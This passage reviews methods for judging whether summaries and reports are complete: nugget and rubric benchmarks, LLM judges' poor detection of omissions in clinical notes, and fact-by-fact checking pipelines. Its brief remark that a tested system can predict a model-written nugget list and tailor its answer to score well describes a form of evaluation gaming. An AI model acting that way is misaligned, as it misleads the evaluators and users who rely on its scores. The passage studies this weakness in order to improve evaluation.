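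The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a similar evaluation of reports, which still used human-curated nuggets even where a program did the matching. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) generated nuggets automatically for the same reports, and the resulting scores had a tau of 0.734 with scores from the manual nuggets. The same automatic judge matched both sets of nuggets to the reports, so this figure compares only the lists. The 0.727 from 2024 also reflected differences in matching, so the two figures can't show whether automatic lists have improved. Scores from different automatic lists agreed only moderately with each other.

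*Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out another weakness of automatic lists. If a model wrote the nuggets, a system under test can generate similar ones and write its answer to match them. A high score could then reflect how well the system predicted the list rather than how well it covered the sources.

### Rubrics for research reports

Evaluating systems that search the web and write long reports requires an even broader list, usually called a *rubric*. *DRBench Pro* (2026) derives each entry from a link in a tree of related facts. It combines the judge's scores up the tree into one measure of breadth, across different lines of research, and one of depth, along a single line. These measures distinguish a report that mentions every subject superficially from one that covers a single subject well.

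Other evaluations are more lenient about what counts as covered. The judge in *DR³-Eval* (2026) gives full credit if a report includes more than half of an entry's core meaning, and it must prefer false positives to false negatives when uncertain. If an entry stated that closing the library would save £180,000 a year before subtracting the cost of a mobile library, a report that gave only the £180,000 figure might well get full credit. This leniency reduces unfair penalties for paraphrase, but it hides the kind of omission that misleads the first reader.

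*CogGen* (2026) uses a general scale from 1 to 5, with the top score for a report that covers all the important aspects of its topic. Without a list of those aspects, a judge has to decide what they are while reading the report, which caused trouble for the annotators in TofuEval. A model that scores one report at a time wouldn't be influenced by other summaries, but the report itself could still affect which aspects the model treats as important.

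In *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 checks the research plan against the rubric before the system writes anything. The score is the percentage of rubric entries that the plan fully covers. This could catch a neglected subject while it is still easy to fix. But some entries can't be judged from a plan and still count against it, and the finished report may omit something that the plan included.

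### Can a rubric show that nothing is missing?

A perfect score shows only that the report covers the rubric. Chen and colleagues' proof about certifying completeness applies to the rubric as much as to the report. Reading the whole source cannot solve this problem here, because nobody can read every web page that might be relevant to a research question.

Published checks of rubrics often don't measure whether important facts are missing. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) reports a precision of 0.83 and a groundedness of 1.0 for its generated nuggets. This is evidence that the nuggets are mostly accurate and not invented, but neither figure would change if the list lacked half of the important facts.

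*Don't Stop Early* (2026) searched more thoroughly for missing questions. Its evaluators started with 90 questions that a sales report should answer, based on expert knowledge and company data. A model then analysed reports by three research systems and produced another 83 candidates. Annotators judged the relevance of each question and suggested missing ones. This method can reveal subjects the experts forgot, but not those that all three systems and the annotators also missed.

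The judge often can't make up for an incomplete rubric either. *CompareDR* (2026) gives the judge only the question, the report and a fixed rubric. The judge may request an outside check of a doubtful claim, but not of coverage or missing content. If the rubric's writers missed the postponed vote, the judge would not mark down a report that also missed it.

Evaluators can estimate how much a rubric misses by having two teams each write one independently. Suppose one team lists 20 required facts and the other 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's facts. If it also found 60% of all the required facts, there are 25 in total, and the two lists together contain 23 of them. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same search engine or model, because they will tend to miss the same facts.

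Evaluators could avoid that problem by planting facts. They could add a few documents to a closed collection, including one that undermines the question's premise, and count how often the rubric's writers list the facts those documents establish.

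## What LLM judges miss when asked whether a summary is complete

Listing facts takes time, so evaluators often skip it and ask a language model whether anything is missing. This model, called an *LLM judge*, reads the source and the summary, then returns a verdict or a score. LLM judges are the standard check on AI scribes, the programs that draft clinical notes from consultations, because clinicians can't compare every note with its transcript.

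Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges notice omissions. They started with 112 clinical notes that they had corrected using a list of facts from each transcript. They used these to make 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered.

Fox and colleagues compared eight judge designs, formed by combining three two-way choices. The judge checks only whether the transcript supports everything in the note, or also checks whether the note leaves out anything important. It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers once, or eight times, in which case the researchers average the results after pulling in the extremes. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model without reasoning and with at most 1,024 tokens per answer. The researchers chose this setup to match the budgets of deployed applications.

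### Two ways to score a judge

*Paired discrimination* measures how often a judge scores a flawed note below its intact version. A tie counts as half, and 0.5 is chance. In single-note detection, which is closer to real use, the judge sees one note and either flags it or doesn't. An invented example with four notes shows how much the two measures can differ.

| Note | Score when intact | Score with one fact removed | Credit |
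|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The paired discrimination is high, at 3.5/4, or 0.875. But if the judge flags any note that scores 7 or below, it flags both the flawed and the intact versions of C and D. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are then both 50%, so a flagged note is no more likely to be missing a fact than an unflagged one.

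A missing fact lowers a note's score by at most one point, while scores for intact notes differ by up to three, so a low score alone doesn't show that a fact is missing. Nobody checking a real note has its intact version, so paired discrimination measures only how well a judge does with help that isn't available in practice.

### Results for the eight designs

In the table, "support" means the judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note. The last two columns give the rates for single notes with omissions and for intact notes, averaged over three runs.

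| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commission errors | Paired, omissions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
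| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design scored much higher on commission errors (0.79 to 0.94) than on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The omission range slightly understates how well the judges can detect omissions, because the prompts in four of the designs didn't ask about them, and a judge looking only for unsupported statements can be expected to score 0.500. The four designs that did ask scored 0.54 to 0.63, which is still poor.

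None of the eight judge designs detected omissions in single notes well enough to be useful. The two yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the intact ones. For the scored designs, the detection rate never exceeded the false alarm rate by more than chance would explain. A different threshold wouldn't have helped, because the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was between 0.503 and 0.575 across the eight designs. For comparison, the first design in the table flagged 84% of the notes with a commission error.

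The best design (the last row) did better on some omissions than on others.

| Omissions | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|
| Critical fact | 0.683 |
| Supporting fact | 0.586 |
| Peripheral fact | 0.568 |
| Nothing left elsewhere in the note | 0.690 |
| A fragment left | 0.607 |
| A full restatement left | 0.526 |

The two halves of the table overlap, since 57% of the complete removals involved critical facts, compared with 39% of the removals that left a restatement. If severity had the same effect in both groups, this difference would explain only about 0.015 of the 0.164 gap between them. What remains elsewhere in the note therefore seems to matter independently of severity, although the differences in flag rates for the same fact removed in different ways were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

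A judge may be right not to flag a missing fact if the note restates it elsewhere, but excluding the 57 notes with a restatement raises the overall figure only from 0.634 to about 0.66. The best design also failed to flag some notes with indisputable omissions. In three runs, it never flagged a note that left out the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, or one that left out a positive Murphy's sign, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder.

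### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to improve the judges, three of which are in the table above. Asking about completeness as well as support raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.036 to 0.082. On single notes, it mainly made the judge flag more notes overall. For the yes-or-no judge asked once, detection rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, while false alarms rose from 8.9% to 31.8%.

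Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The narrower question produces about 90 flags, 10 of them correct, and the broader question produces about 326, 40 of them correct. The share of correct flags rises from 11% to 12%, compared with 10% for notes picked at random.

Asking a judge to check completeness can also make it look better at catching commission errors when it hasn't improved. MEDEC is a collection of clinical texts in which physicians labelled wrong statements, with no omissions among them. When Fox and colleagues added a request to check completeness to a judge's prompt, the share of MEDEC's errors it caught rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. With false alarms held at 10%, both prompts caught the same share of errors.

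Asking for a score instead of a yes or no raised paired discrimination by 0.043 to 0.073, but it made the judge flag everything less often. Asking eight times and averaging the scores added another 0.009 to 0.052. Averaging breaks ties in both directions. In the scored design that asks about completeness, it raised the share of pairs in the right order from 27% to 43% and the share in the wrong order from 10% to 16%, so counting only correctly ordered pairs overstates the gain.

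Changing the wording of the judge's prompt worked a little better. Composo, the company where the researchers work, uses a judge whose prompt states that omissions are not errors. Fox and colleagues compared this prompt with one without that statement and one that told the judge to report clinically significant omissions. Deleting the statement lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, while the instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts.

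The third version looks like a real improvement, since detection nearly doubled from the second version with no measured downside. It misses the researchers' standard for usable detection only because they set the limit on false alarms at 10%. Their hand-written prompt, which includes eight worked examples of omissions, meets the standard. It caught 8.4% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, a difference larger than chance would explain. A judge that catches so few isn't much use, but this result means the claim that nothing works on single notes is safe only for the eight basic designs.

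The last remedy was GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite the prompt based on the mistakes, and keeps the new version if it scores better. The best prompt from the first search falsely flagged 2 of 22 intact notes (9.1%) during development. On the full set of notes, its false-alarm rate was 21.9%, almost as high as its detection rate of 23.0%.

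A later prompt search, aimed at the best of the eight designs, held out 47 consultations for a final test. The winning prompt gained 0.004 in paired discrimination on them, far less than the variation between runs. It caught 11 of 131 omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, while the original prompt caught 17 at the same rate. These searches were handicapped because the judge answered every candidate prompt without reasoning. Under the first search's winning prompt, the judge had to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, which is hard to do in a short answer without reasoning first.

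### More reasoning and a different model

Fox and colleagues then gave three of the prompts a reasoning budget of up to 12,000 tokens and changed nothing else. The table shows paired discrimination on 131 omissions.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support and completeness, scored, asked once | 0.570 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| Hand-written, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
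| Winner of the first automatic search | 0.546 | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

Reasoning clearly improved scores for two of the three prompts, and the plain prompt with reasoning did as well as the one from the automatic search. Reasoning didn't help when the note still contained a full restatement elsewhere, and scores in those cases stayed between 0.495 and 0.546.

Fox and colleagues write that reasoning widened the gap between omissions and commission errors, but that claim rests on 20 commission errors. For the winner of the automatic search, they also have results on the full set, where the gap was 0.31 both with and without reasoning.

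They didn't test whether the plain prompt with reasoning can flag single notes reliably. That test is important because someone checking a record that includes a drug allergy might well pay for a few thousand tokens of reasoning. The poor single-note results in the main experiment apply to judges that answer straight away.

They also ran two of the eight designs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On paired discrimination, the scored judge asked about support and completeness in a single prompt reached 0.961 for commission errors and 0.683 for omissions, so the gap remained. But Gemini was much better than the GPT model at flagging single notes with the same prompt. It caught 19.9% of omissions and falsely flagged 2.1% of intact notes, while the GPT model caught 4.7% and falsely flagged 5.7%.

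Its detection rate rose to 44.9%, with 9.6% false alarms, when every score below a perfect 10 counted as a flag. Fox and colleagues caution that this threshold depends on the judge usually giving intact notes a 10, which may not hold for other notes. They also chose the threshold by trying different ones on the same data. Still, a plain question asked once met their standard for usable detection, so the failure on single notes does not apply to all LLM judges.

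It's unclear how much of Gemini's better result is due to the model itself, because Google's service doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off. Gemini ran at the lowest reasoning setting, while the GPT model used no reasoning. Even Gemini missed more than half of the omissions, and it scored 0.509 when a restatement survived.

### How strong is this evidence?

The study is a preprint, and its authors build evaluation tools commercially. They recommend their own method over the judges that performed poorly in their tests, so weak results for ordinary judges strengthen their case. However, they also report that Composo's own production judge scored only 0.518 on omissions, and they have released the prompts and the judgements on the benchmark so that others can check the analysis.

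The researchers planted the omissions one at a time in notes that were otherwise as complete as they could make them, but real notes are messier. Fox and colleagues ran the best design on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. It flagged 29.9% of the 87 notes in which a panel of models had verified an omission and 9.8% of the 174 in which the panel found nothing. This is much better than on planted omissions, where the corresponding rates were 8.3% and 6.5%. But the 87 notes had 284 verified problems of all kinds, an average of more than three each, so the judge may have flagged many for commission errors.

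Planted commission errors may also be too easy to find. The best design scored 0.939 on them and 0.827 on the physician-labelled errors in MEDEC. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because MEDEC has no transcripts to check against, but the real gap between detecting commission errors and detecting omissions may be somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

The most serious weakness is in the omission labels. The researchers know that each fact was in the transcript and that they removed it from the note, but no independent clinicians judged whether its absence makes the note deficient. Fox, the lead author, did the physician checks on samples of the material. Some of the 293 omissions are probably facts that most doctors would leave out, and a judge that doesn't flag those isn't making a mistake. This objection is weaker for critical facts, and 0.683 is a poor score for those.

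### Clinicians and judges look for different gaps

Two other studies compare judges with clinicians directly. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions left out something that mattered for the patient's safety. This is harder in one respect than checking a summary, because there is no source and the judge has to know what a good answer would contain.

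The study used two datasets. In MedExpert, clinicians marked the omissions in 540 answers and graded the harm each could do. In HealthBench, clinicians wrote criteria for what an answer should include, and GPT-4.1 checked 1,281 answers against them. Three models acted as judges: Llama 3.3-70B, a medical model called OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-5 Mini. Each used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a question-specific checklist.

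The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56 on MedExpert and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench, with GPT-5 Mini and the five-point scale scoring highest. A hospital that wanted to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would have to send at least 90% of all answers to a clinician, so the judge would save almost no work. Checklists scored 0.85 to 0.93 on HealthBench, but DeLucia and colleagues exclude that result because the judges used the same criteria that defined the right answers. On MedExpert, where a model wrote the checklists, the checklists scored 0.50 or 0.51.

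Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for gaps had much the same effect as the remedies tried on clinical notes. With the three-point scale, Llama went from catching 4% of HealthBench's incomplete answers to catching 47%. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to judges flagging more answers overall. In this case the AUROC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.63, so part of the gain came from getting better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. Across all twelve comparisons, though, the AUROC rose by less than 0.02 on average.

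When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, GPT-5 Mini compared their explanations. It found the same core concern in only 24.6% of cases, partial overlap in 45.2% and entirely different concerns in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't tell her to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. An automatic repair based on the judge's feedback would have made the answer longer without adding the clinician's warning.

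When the judge flagged an answer that the clinician had accepted, it was usually objecting to a gap that didn't matter much (50% to 81% of cases, depending on the method). When it passed an answer that the clinician had rejected, its explanation showed no awareness of the omission in 49% to 77% of cases. On the three-point scale, worked examples reduced this share from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the judge then more often noticed the omission and dismissed it as minor. A model also sorted these explanations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

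Fox and colleagues cite these results as independent support for their own. The results do support the view that judges are bad at assessing completeness, but they can't show that omissions are harder to find than false statements, because DeLucia and colleagues didn't test judges on false statements.

The other comparison with clinicians uses real omissions in hospital summaries. Lin and colleagues compared their own detector with a set of LLM judges based on GPT-5-mini. Each system listed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 summaries written by a language model. Two clinicians reviewed the candidates without knowing which system had produced them.

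| | Lin and colleagues' detector | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Candidates confirmed by both | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The judges found omissions that clinicians cared about, but had trouble listing ten of them. When the clinicians looked only at the top candidate, the two systems did about equally well. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other. At least one of them confirmed 141 of the detector's candidates, but the other rejected 70 of those. This disagreement limits how closely a judge can match the clinicians' decisions.

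### A study with the opposite result

In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) report that judges caught far more omissions than hallucinations in mental health chatbots' replies. Their example of an omission is a reply that suggests someone with thoughts of self-harm talk to a friend but gives no crisis line, and their example of a hallucination is a recommendation of an invented drug, "Anxiolyze-500".

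The table shows Hussain and colleagues' results on replies labelled by clinicians, patients, carers and others. They don't give false-alarm rates, but these can be calculated from their figures for precision, recall and accuracy.

| Judge | Omissions caught | Implied false alarms | Hallucinations caught | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 57% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 51% | 15% | 3% |
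| o3 | 86% | 76% | 8% | 2% |

Much of the judges' apparent success at detecting omissions comes from over-flagging, since they also flagged more than half of the replies that had none. The text of the paper gives o3 a recall of 100% with a precision of 18.6%, which is about what a judge would get by flagging everything. The judges flagged hallucinations far less readily, so the higher recall for omissions mostly reflects a lower threshold. Fox and colleagues call this a difference of task and metric rather than a contradiction, which seems right for these figures.

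On a second, public dataset, GPT-4o-mini caught 49% of the omissions but only 1.6% of the hallucinations. Its implied false alarm rate for omissions was about 18%, so it could tell complete replies from incomplete ones better than chance. This may be because the missing content is predictable. A reply about self-harm should almost always mention emergency help, so a judge can look for it without working out what this particular person needs. A judge can't predict in the same way that one patient's transcript will mention a penicillin allergy.

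The labels in the main dataset may also be unreliable. Hussain and colleagues measured how well individual annotators matched the final labels, and members of the general public (F1 of 0.67) did better than licensed mental health providers (F1 of 0.43). The groups were small, at 15 and 9 people, but the result raises doubts about whether the labels reflect clinical judgement.

Fox and colleagues report that Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) changed clinical notes in three languages and found that a judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications, which is consistent with the usual pattern.

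### Evidence outside medicine

The closest evidence from other fields comes from the answer keys of Chen and colleagues and from AbsenceBench, where models also had more trouble with missing items than with added ones. Both make it less likely that the difficulty is limited to clinical notes, but neither measures how well a judge assesses a summary of a meeting or a news story.

Researchers could test this directly with little effort by removing a decision from some meeting summaries, altering a decision in others, and asking current models about each summary with reasoning switched on. The 80 pairs of meeting summaries that Karkehabadi and colleagues used would be a good starting point.

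## Checking a summary against a list of facts, one at a time

LLM judges do poorly when simply asked whether a summary leaves out anything important. *Enumerate-then-check* gives the judge specific facts to look for. A model first lists the key facts in the source, then a model checks whether the summary includes each one.

### Questions first, then key facts

An early version of the idea used questions instead of facts. *QuestEval* (2021) generates questions from the source and has a model try to answer them from the summary. A question that the summary can't answer points to a possible omission. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which reuses the method, describes its two main ingredients. A separate model gives each question q a weight w(q) for its importance to the source, and the answering model estimates the probability a(q) that the text contains an answer. The recall of the summary is the weighted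 average:

recall = Σ w(q) × a(q) / Σ w(q)

Take three questions about the hospital stay in the first section, and suppose that the summary includes only the allergy.

| Question | w(q) | a(q) | w(q) × a(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the patient allergic to? | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| When does she need a blood test? | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| How many nights did she stay? | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The recall is 0.915/1.9, or about 0.48. Most of the loss comes from the blood test question, which has a high weight and almost no chance of being answered. A summary with the wrong date for the test could still score well, because a(q) measures whether the summary seems to answer the question, not whether the answer is right.

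*QuestEval* reports that its scores, which don't require a reference summary, correlated "dramatically better" with human judgements than existing measures did. But the full score also covers whether the summary is consistent with the source, so the correlation doesn't show how well the recall part finds omissions.

*FineSurE* (2024) uses a large language model to match key facts to the summary directly, without using questions. People can supply the list of key facts, or the model can extract it. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) restates the completeness score as the number of key facts matched in the summary divided by the total number of key facts, with every fact weighted equally.

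*FineSurE* agreed with human completeness scores much more closely than other automatic evaluators did when people wrote the key facts, and it kept a lead when GPT-4 wrote them. Agreement on whether a summary included each fact was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha. The method also beat a version of G-Eval, a judge that scores summaries on named criteria, whose prompts the researchers had adapted to use the key facts. This result was an early sign that giving a judge the right list of facts may not be enough.

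Both methods, like the omission scores of Schumacher and colleagues, were designed mainly to compare summarisers. Someone checking a single summary also needs a rule for deciding whether to send it back.

### The procedure step by step

Fox and colleagues built a full version for clinical notes, with a decision at the end. It has five steps.

1. **Extract.** A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts with evidence for each. The lists averaged 39.2 facts.
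2. **Audit.** A second model removes facts that the transcript doesn't support, duplicates, and details that nobody would expect in a note. This left 37.6 facts on average.
3. **Grade.** In the same call, the second model grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, using a written rubric.
4. **Check.** A third model receives the note and the numbered list, and returns a verdict for each number: fully present, partly present or absent.
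5. **Decide.** A program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The first step has to exclude the note because a model given the note might list only the facts already in it. To enforce this, a program searches each extraction and audit prompt for passages from the consultation's notes and stops the run if it finds one. The checker doesn't see the severity grades, since having a fact labeled critical might change how thoroughly it searches for that fact.

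Between the last two steps, another model rechecks the facts marked absent. It can change a fact to present only by quoting the words in the note that state it. In one test it changed 79 of 299 facts to present, but this did not measurably change which notes the pipeline could distinguish.

In the hospital example, Summaries A and B both had a weighted coverage of 6/10. The rubric counts a fact as critical if its absence could change what the next clinician does, so the blood test and the doubled dose are both critical. The program would therefore flag A for omitting the blood test and B for omitting the doubled dose, and whoever repairs the summaries would know what to add to each.

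### Why an average hides a missing fact

Averaging the verdicts into a coverage score and flagging notes below a threshold works badly with long lists, because one omission barely changes the score. A note that includes 37 of 38 facts has a coverage of 97.4%, even if the missing fact is a drug allergy. Another note might omit two minor facts that a sensible doctor would leave out, which gives it a coverage of 94.7%. Any threshold that flags the note missing the allergy also flags the one missing only minor facts.

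Weighting the facts by severity helps, but not enough. The pipeline's weighted scores still averaged 0.953 for intact notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues compared the average with the rule on the same verdicts, for 131 notes with an omission and 47 intact ones. With one false alarm among the intact notes (2.1%), the best threshold on the average caught 10 of the notes with an omission (7.6%), while the rule caught 27 (20.6%) with no extra calls to a model.

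They devised the rule after seeing these verdicts, which could have made it look better than it is. But it also worked on an earlier, smaller set of verdicts, where it caught 25.0% of omissions and flagged 6.2% of intact notes. On the full benchmark, it caught 72 of 293 omissions (24.6%) and flagged 3 of 112 intact notes (2.7%). Among the 162 omissions that hadn't influenced the rule, it caught 27.8%.

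The rule still misses most omissions, including three in five of the critical ones. Extending it to supporting facts raises detection to 59.0%, but it then flags 35.7% of intact notes, because good notes often leave supporting facts out. Much of the original rule's low false-alarm rate therefore comes from the severity grades.

Those grades are somewhat too high. Without seeing the pipeline's grades, the study's physician author graded ten of the facts that had triggered the rule and called only one critical. After reading the pipeline's reasons, he accepted six, and he considered all ten at least worth recording. A flag seems to be good evidence that the note omits something useful, but weaker evidence that the patient is at risk.

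### The same procedure in a single prompt

The second method uses the prompt that won the first automatic search. The prompt tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. It was useless when the judge answered without reasoning. With a reasoning budget of up to 12,000 tokens, the judge gave nearly every intact note a perfect 10, so any lower score could be treated as a sign of an omission.

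| | Pipeline with the critical-fact rule | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

The single prompt's higher detection rate is more than chance would explain. However, the 36.9% comes from running it three times and taking the majority verdict, which would cost about $0.14. Single runs at the quoted price caught 38.6% to 41.0% of the omissions, with false alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%. Extraction and audit account for about $0.41 of the pipeline's $0.45 and need to run only once per consultation, so the cost falls to $0.14 per note when about four notes share a transcript.

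If 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the pipeline would flag about 25 of those 100 and 24 intact notes, so about half its flags would be correct. The single prompt would flag about 37 of the 100 and 56 intact notes, so about two in five of its flags would be correct. The balance between detections and false alarms is hard to adjust in either method. Most of the single prompt's detections are notes that scored exactly 9, and the next stricter threshold lowers its detection rate to 14.3% and its false alarm rate to 0.9%.

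Fox and colleagues say the pipeline's main advantage is that its flags identify the missing fact, while the single prompt produces only a score. But the prompt they print also requires the judge to list each omission, with its severity and possible consequences. They don't report how often these lists include the right fact. If the lists usually do, there is much less reason to use the pipeline.

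Both methods flagged notes from 52 of the 112 consultations, the single prompt alone flagged notes from another 25, and the pipeline alone flagged notes from another 7. Running both would catch more omissions than either alone, but it would also produce the false alarms of both, and nobody has measured the result.

### Is it the list or the separate verdicts?

Unlike an ordinary judge, the pipeline has a list of facts and must return a verdict on each one. To separate the effects of these two differences, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for a single score. They compared this judge with a cheaper pipeline that has no audit or severity grades. The table shows paired discrimination on the same 131 omissions.

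| Design | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no list | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| One score, with the list | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| One verdict per fact | 0.786 | – |

Without reasoning, the list adds 0.064 of the 0.216 total gain, or about 30%. Fox and colleagues conclude that the list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

That split is approximate because the score of 0.634 comes from one run, and the judge without a list ranged from 0.508 to 0.603 over three runs. The pipeline's list also differed slightly because it hadn't been through the audit. With reasoning, the list adds only 0.029. The contribution of the separate verdicts is easier to trust, since the pipeline's worst run scored 0.771 and no version of the single-score judge scored close to that.

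A likely explanation for the checker's advantage is that a single score discards information. Even with the list, the ordinary judge used only four different scores for all 198 notes, so many notes with an omission tied with their intact versions. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the advantage. In a small pilot, the checker answered for 36 facts in about 190 tokens, with no reasoning. Giving it more reasoning on an earlier set of notes made it nearly five times as expensive and no better.

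Concrete facts help a judge more than general criteria do, but a list of about 25 seems to be too short. Another judge, G-Eval, splits its judgement into general criteria but never lists the transcript's facts, and it scored 0.568 on the full benchmark. A judge with a checklist of about 25 items drawn from the transcript scored 0.647. A third design, modelled on the open-source evaluation library RAGAS, checked about 62 facts per consultation, and its coverage score was 0.817.

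Beyond a certain point, a longer list stops helping. On the notes that both designs judged, the list of 62 facts scored 0.801 and the cheaper pipeline's list of 39 scored 0.786, a difference within the variation between runs. The longer list is also a poor basis for flags. The RAGAS-style design flagged 98.7% of intact notes under its default rule, which flags any note that doesn't fully cover every fact, so someone still has to decide which facts a good note may leave out.

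Rewriting the checker's instructions did not improve its performance on new notes. The search program expanded them from 564 characters to 3,183, adding sensible advice about doses, negation and uncertainty. In paired discrimination, the new version scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new ones.

These controls support the pipeline better than they support the single prompt. With the same reasoning budget, a plain question about support and completeness did as well on paired discrimination as the prompt that tells the judge to list the facts. The single prompt is useful because it usually gives intact notes a 10, and Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain question with reasoning does the same. On Gemini, the plain question does work with a threshold of 10. The single prompt's results may therefore come more from reasoning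 than from the instruction to list facts.

The pipeline's lead is also smaller with a stronger judge. With Gemini as the judge, the critical-fact rule caught 22.1% of omissions and the plain question caught 16.5%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

### Is the test circular?

Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by listing a transcript's facts and removing one from the note. The pipeline looks for omissions in much the same way, by listing the transcript's facts and checking which one is missing from the note. The same model extracted the facts in both cases, and the pipeline's auditor also helped to verify the test notes. The pipeline might therefore be good at finding only omissions of facts that these models tend to pick out.

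Fox and colleagues raise this objection and offer several replies. The RAGAS-style design did as well as the pipeline on paired discrimination, although it had its own prompts and a different model extracted its facts. When they tested their extraction method on consultations they had written themselves, it found nearly every fact they had listed. The physician author also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. He didn't know which system had given which verdict, and he sided with the pipeline every time.

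The RAGAS-style result is good evidence that the success doesn't depend on shared prompts or a shared extraction model. The physician's review adds less evidence, because the physician had designed the test and because in six of the ten cases the pipeline had named the fact that the researchers removed, so any careful reader should have agreed with it. The researchers also cite DeLucia and colleagues, but that study doesn't show that lists solve the problem.

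None of these replies addresses the false alarms. The researchers had repaired the intact notes using fact lists from the same extraction method, so those notes contain almost every fact the pipeline is likely to check for, and it will rarely find a critical one missing. Real notes haven't been repaired this way, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their false-alarm rates are optimistic for real use.

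### Real notes

They then ran both methods on the 261 notes from three commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had an omission verified by the panel of models, and 174 had no finding.

| Method | Notes with a verified omission, flagged | Notes with no finding, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline with the critical-fact rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, any score below 10 | 85.1% | 44.2% |
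| Single prompt, any score below 8 | 32.2% | 5.2% |

On real notes, both methods caught more than twice the share of omissions they caught on the benchmark, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- to eightfold. Real notes are less complete. The pipeline checked about 37 facts per note in both tests but judged an average of 2.0 absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each benchmark note. The single prompt's threshold failed because it relied on intact notes scoring 10, and only 97 of the 174 real notes did.

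The true false-alarm rates are probably lower than these figures, because the panel's list of problems was incomplete and some of the flags counted as false may be correct. The panel's strictness also matters. In the same audit, the share of notes with something reportable ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the instructions to the reviewers.

With a threshold of 8, the single prompt detected slightly more than the ordinary judge, with about half the false alarms. But the researchers chose this threshold after trying several on the same 261 notes, so it needs to be confirmed on new ones. It may not suit every product either, since the false-alarm rate with the original threshold ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital would need to collect its own checked notes and use them to choose a threshold. The pipeline has no such threshold. Changing which facts count as critical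 might reduce its false alarms, but Fox and colleagues haven't tried this on real notes.

The pipeline usually identified the right problem in the notes it flagged. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes, and in 34 of those 45 (76%), a flag matched an omission found by the panel. A program matched them by shared words, and a stricter setting reduced the share to 58%. This is still some of the best evidence against the charge of circularity, because nobody had planted these omissions.

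### Facts that appear in the wrong place

Both methods failed when the note stated the missing fact somewhere else. The pipeline's rule caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single prompt caught 4 (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

Fox and colleagues call this an open problem, but the instructions explain at least part of it. Under the cheaper pipeline's prompt, a fact in an unexpected section counts as included. Under the single prompt, the judge should not penalise a note for recording a fact once instead of repeating it. A model that follows those instructions should pass most of these notes.

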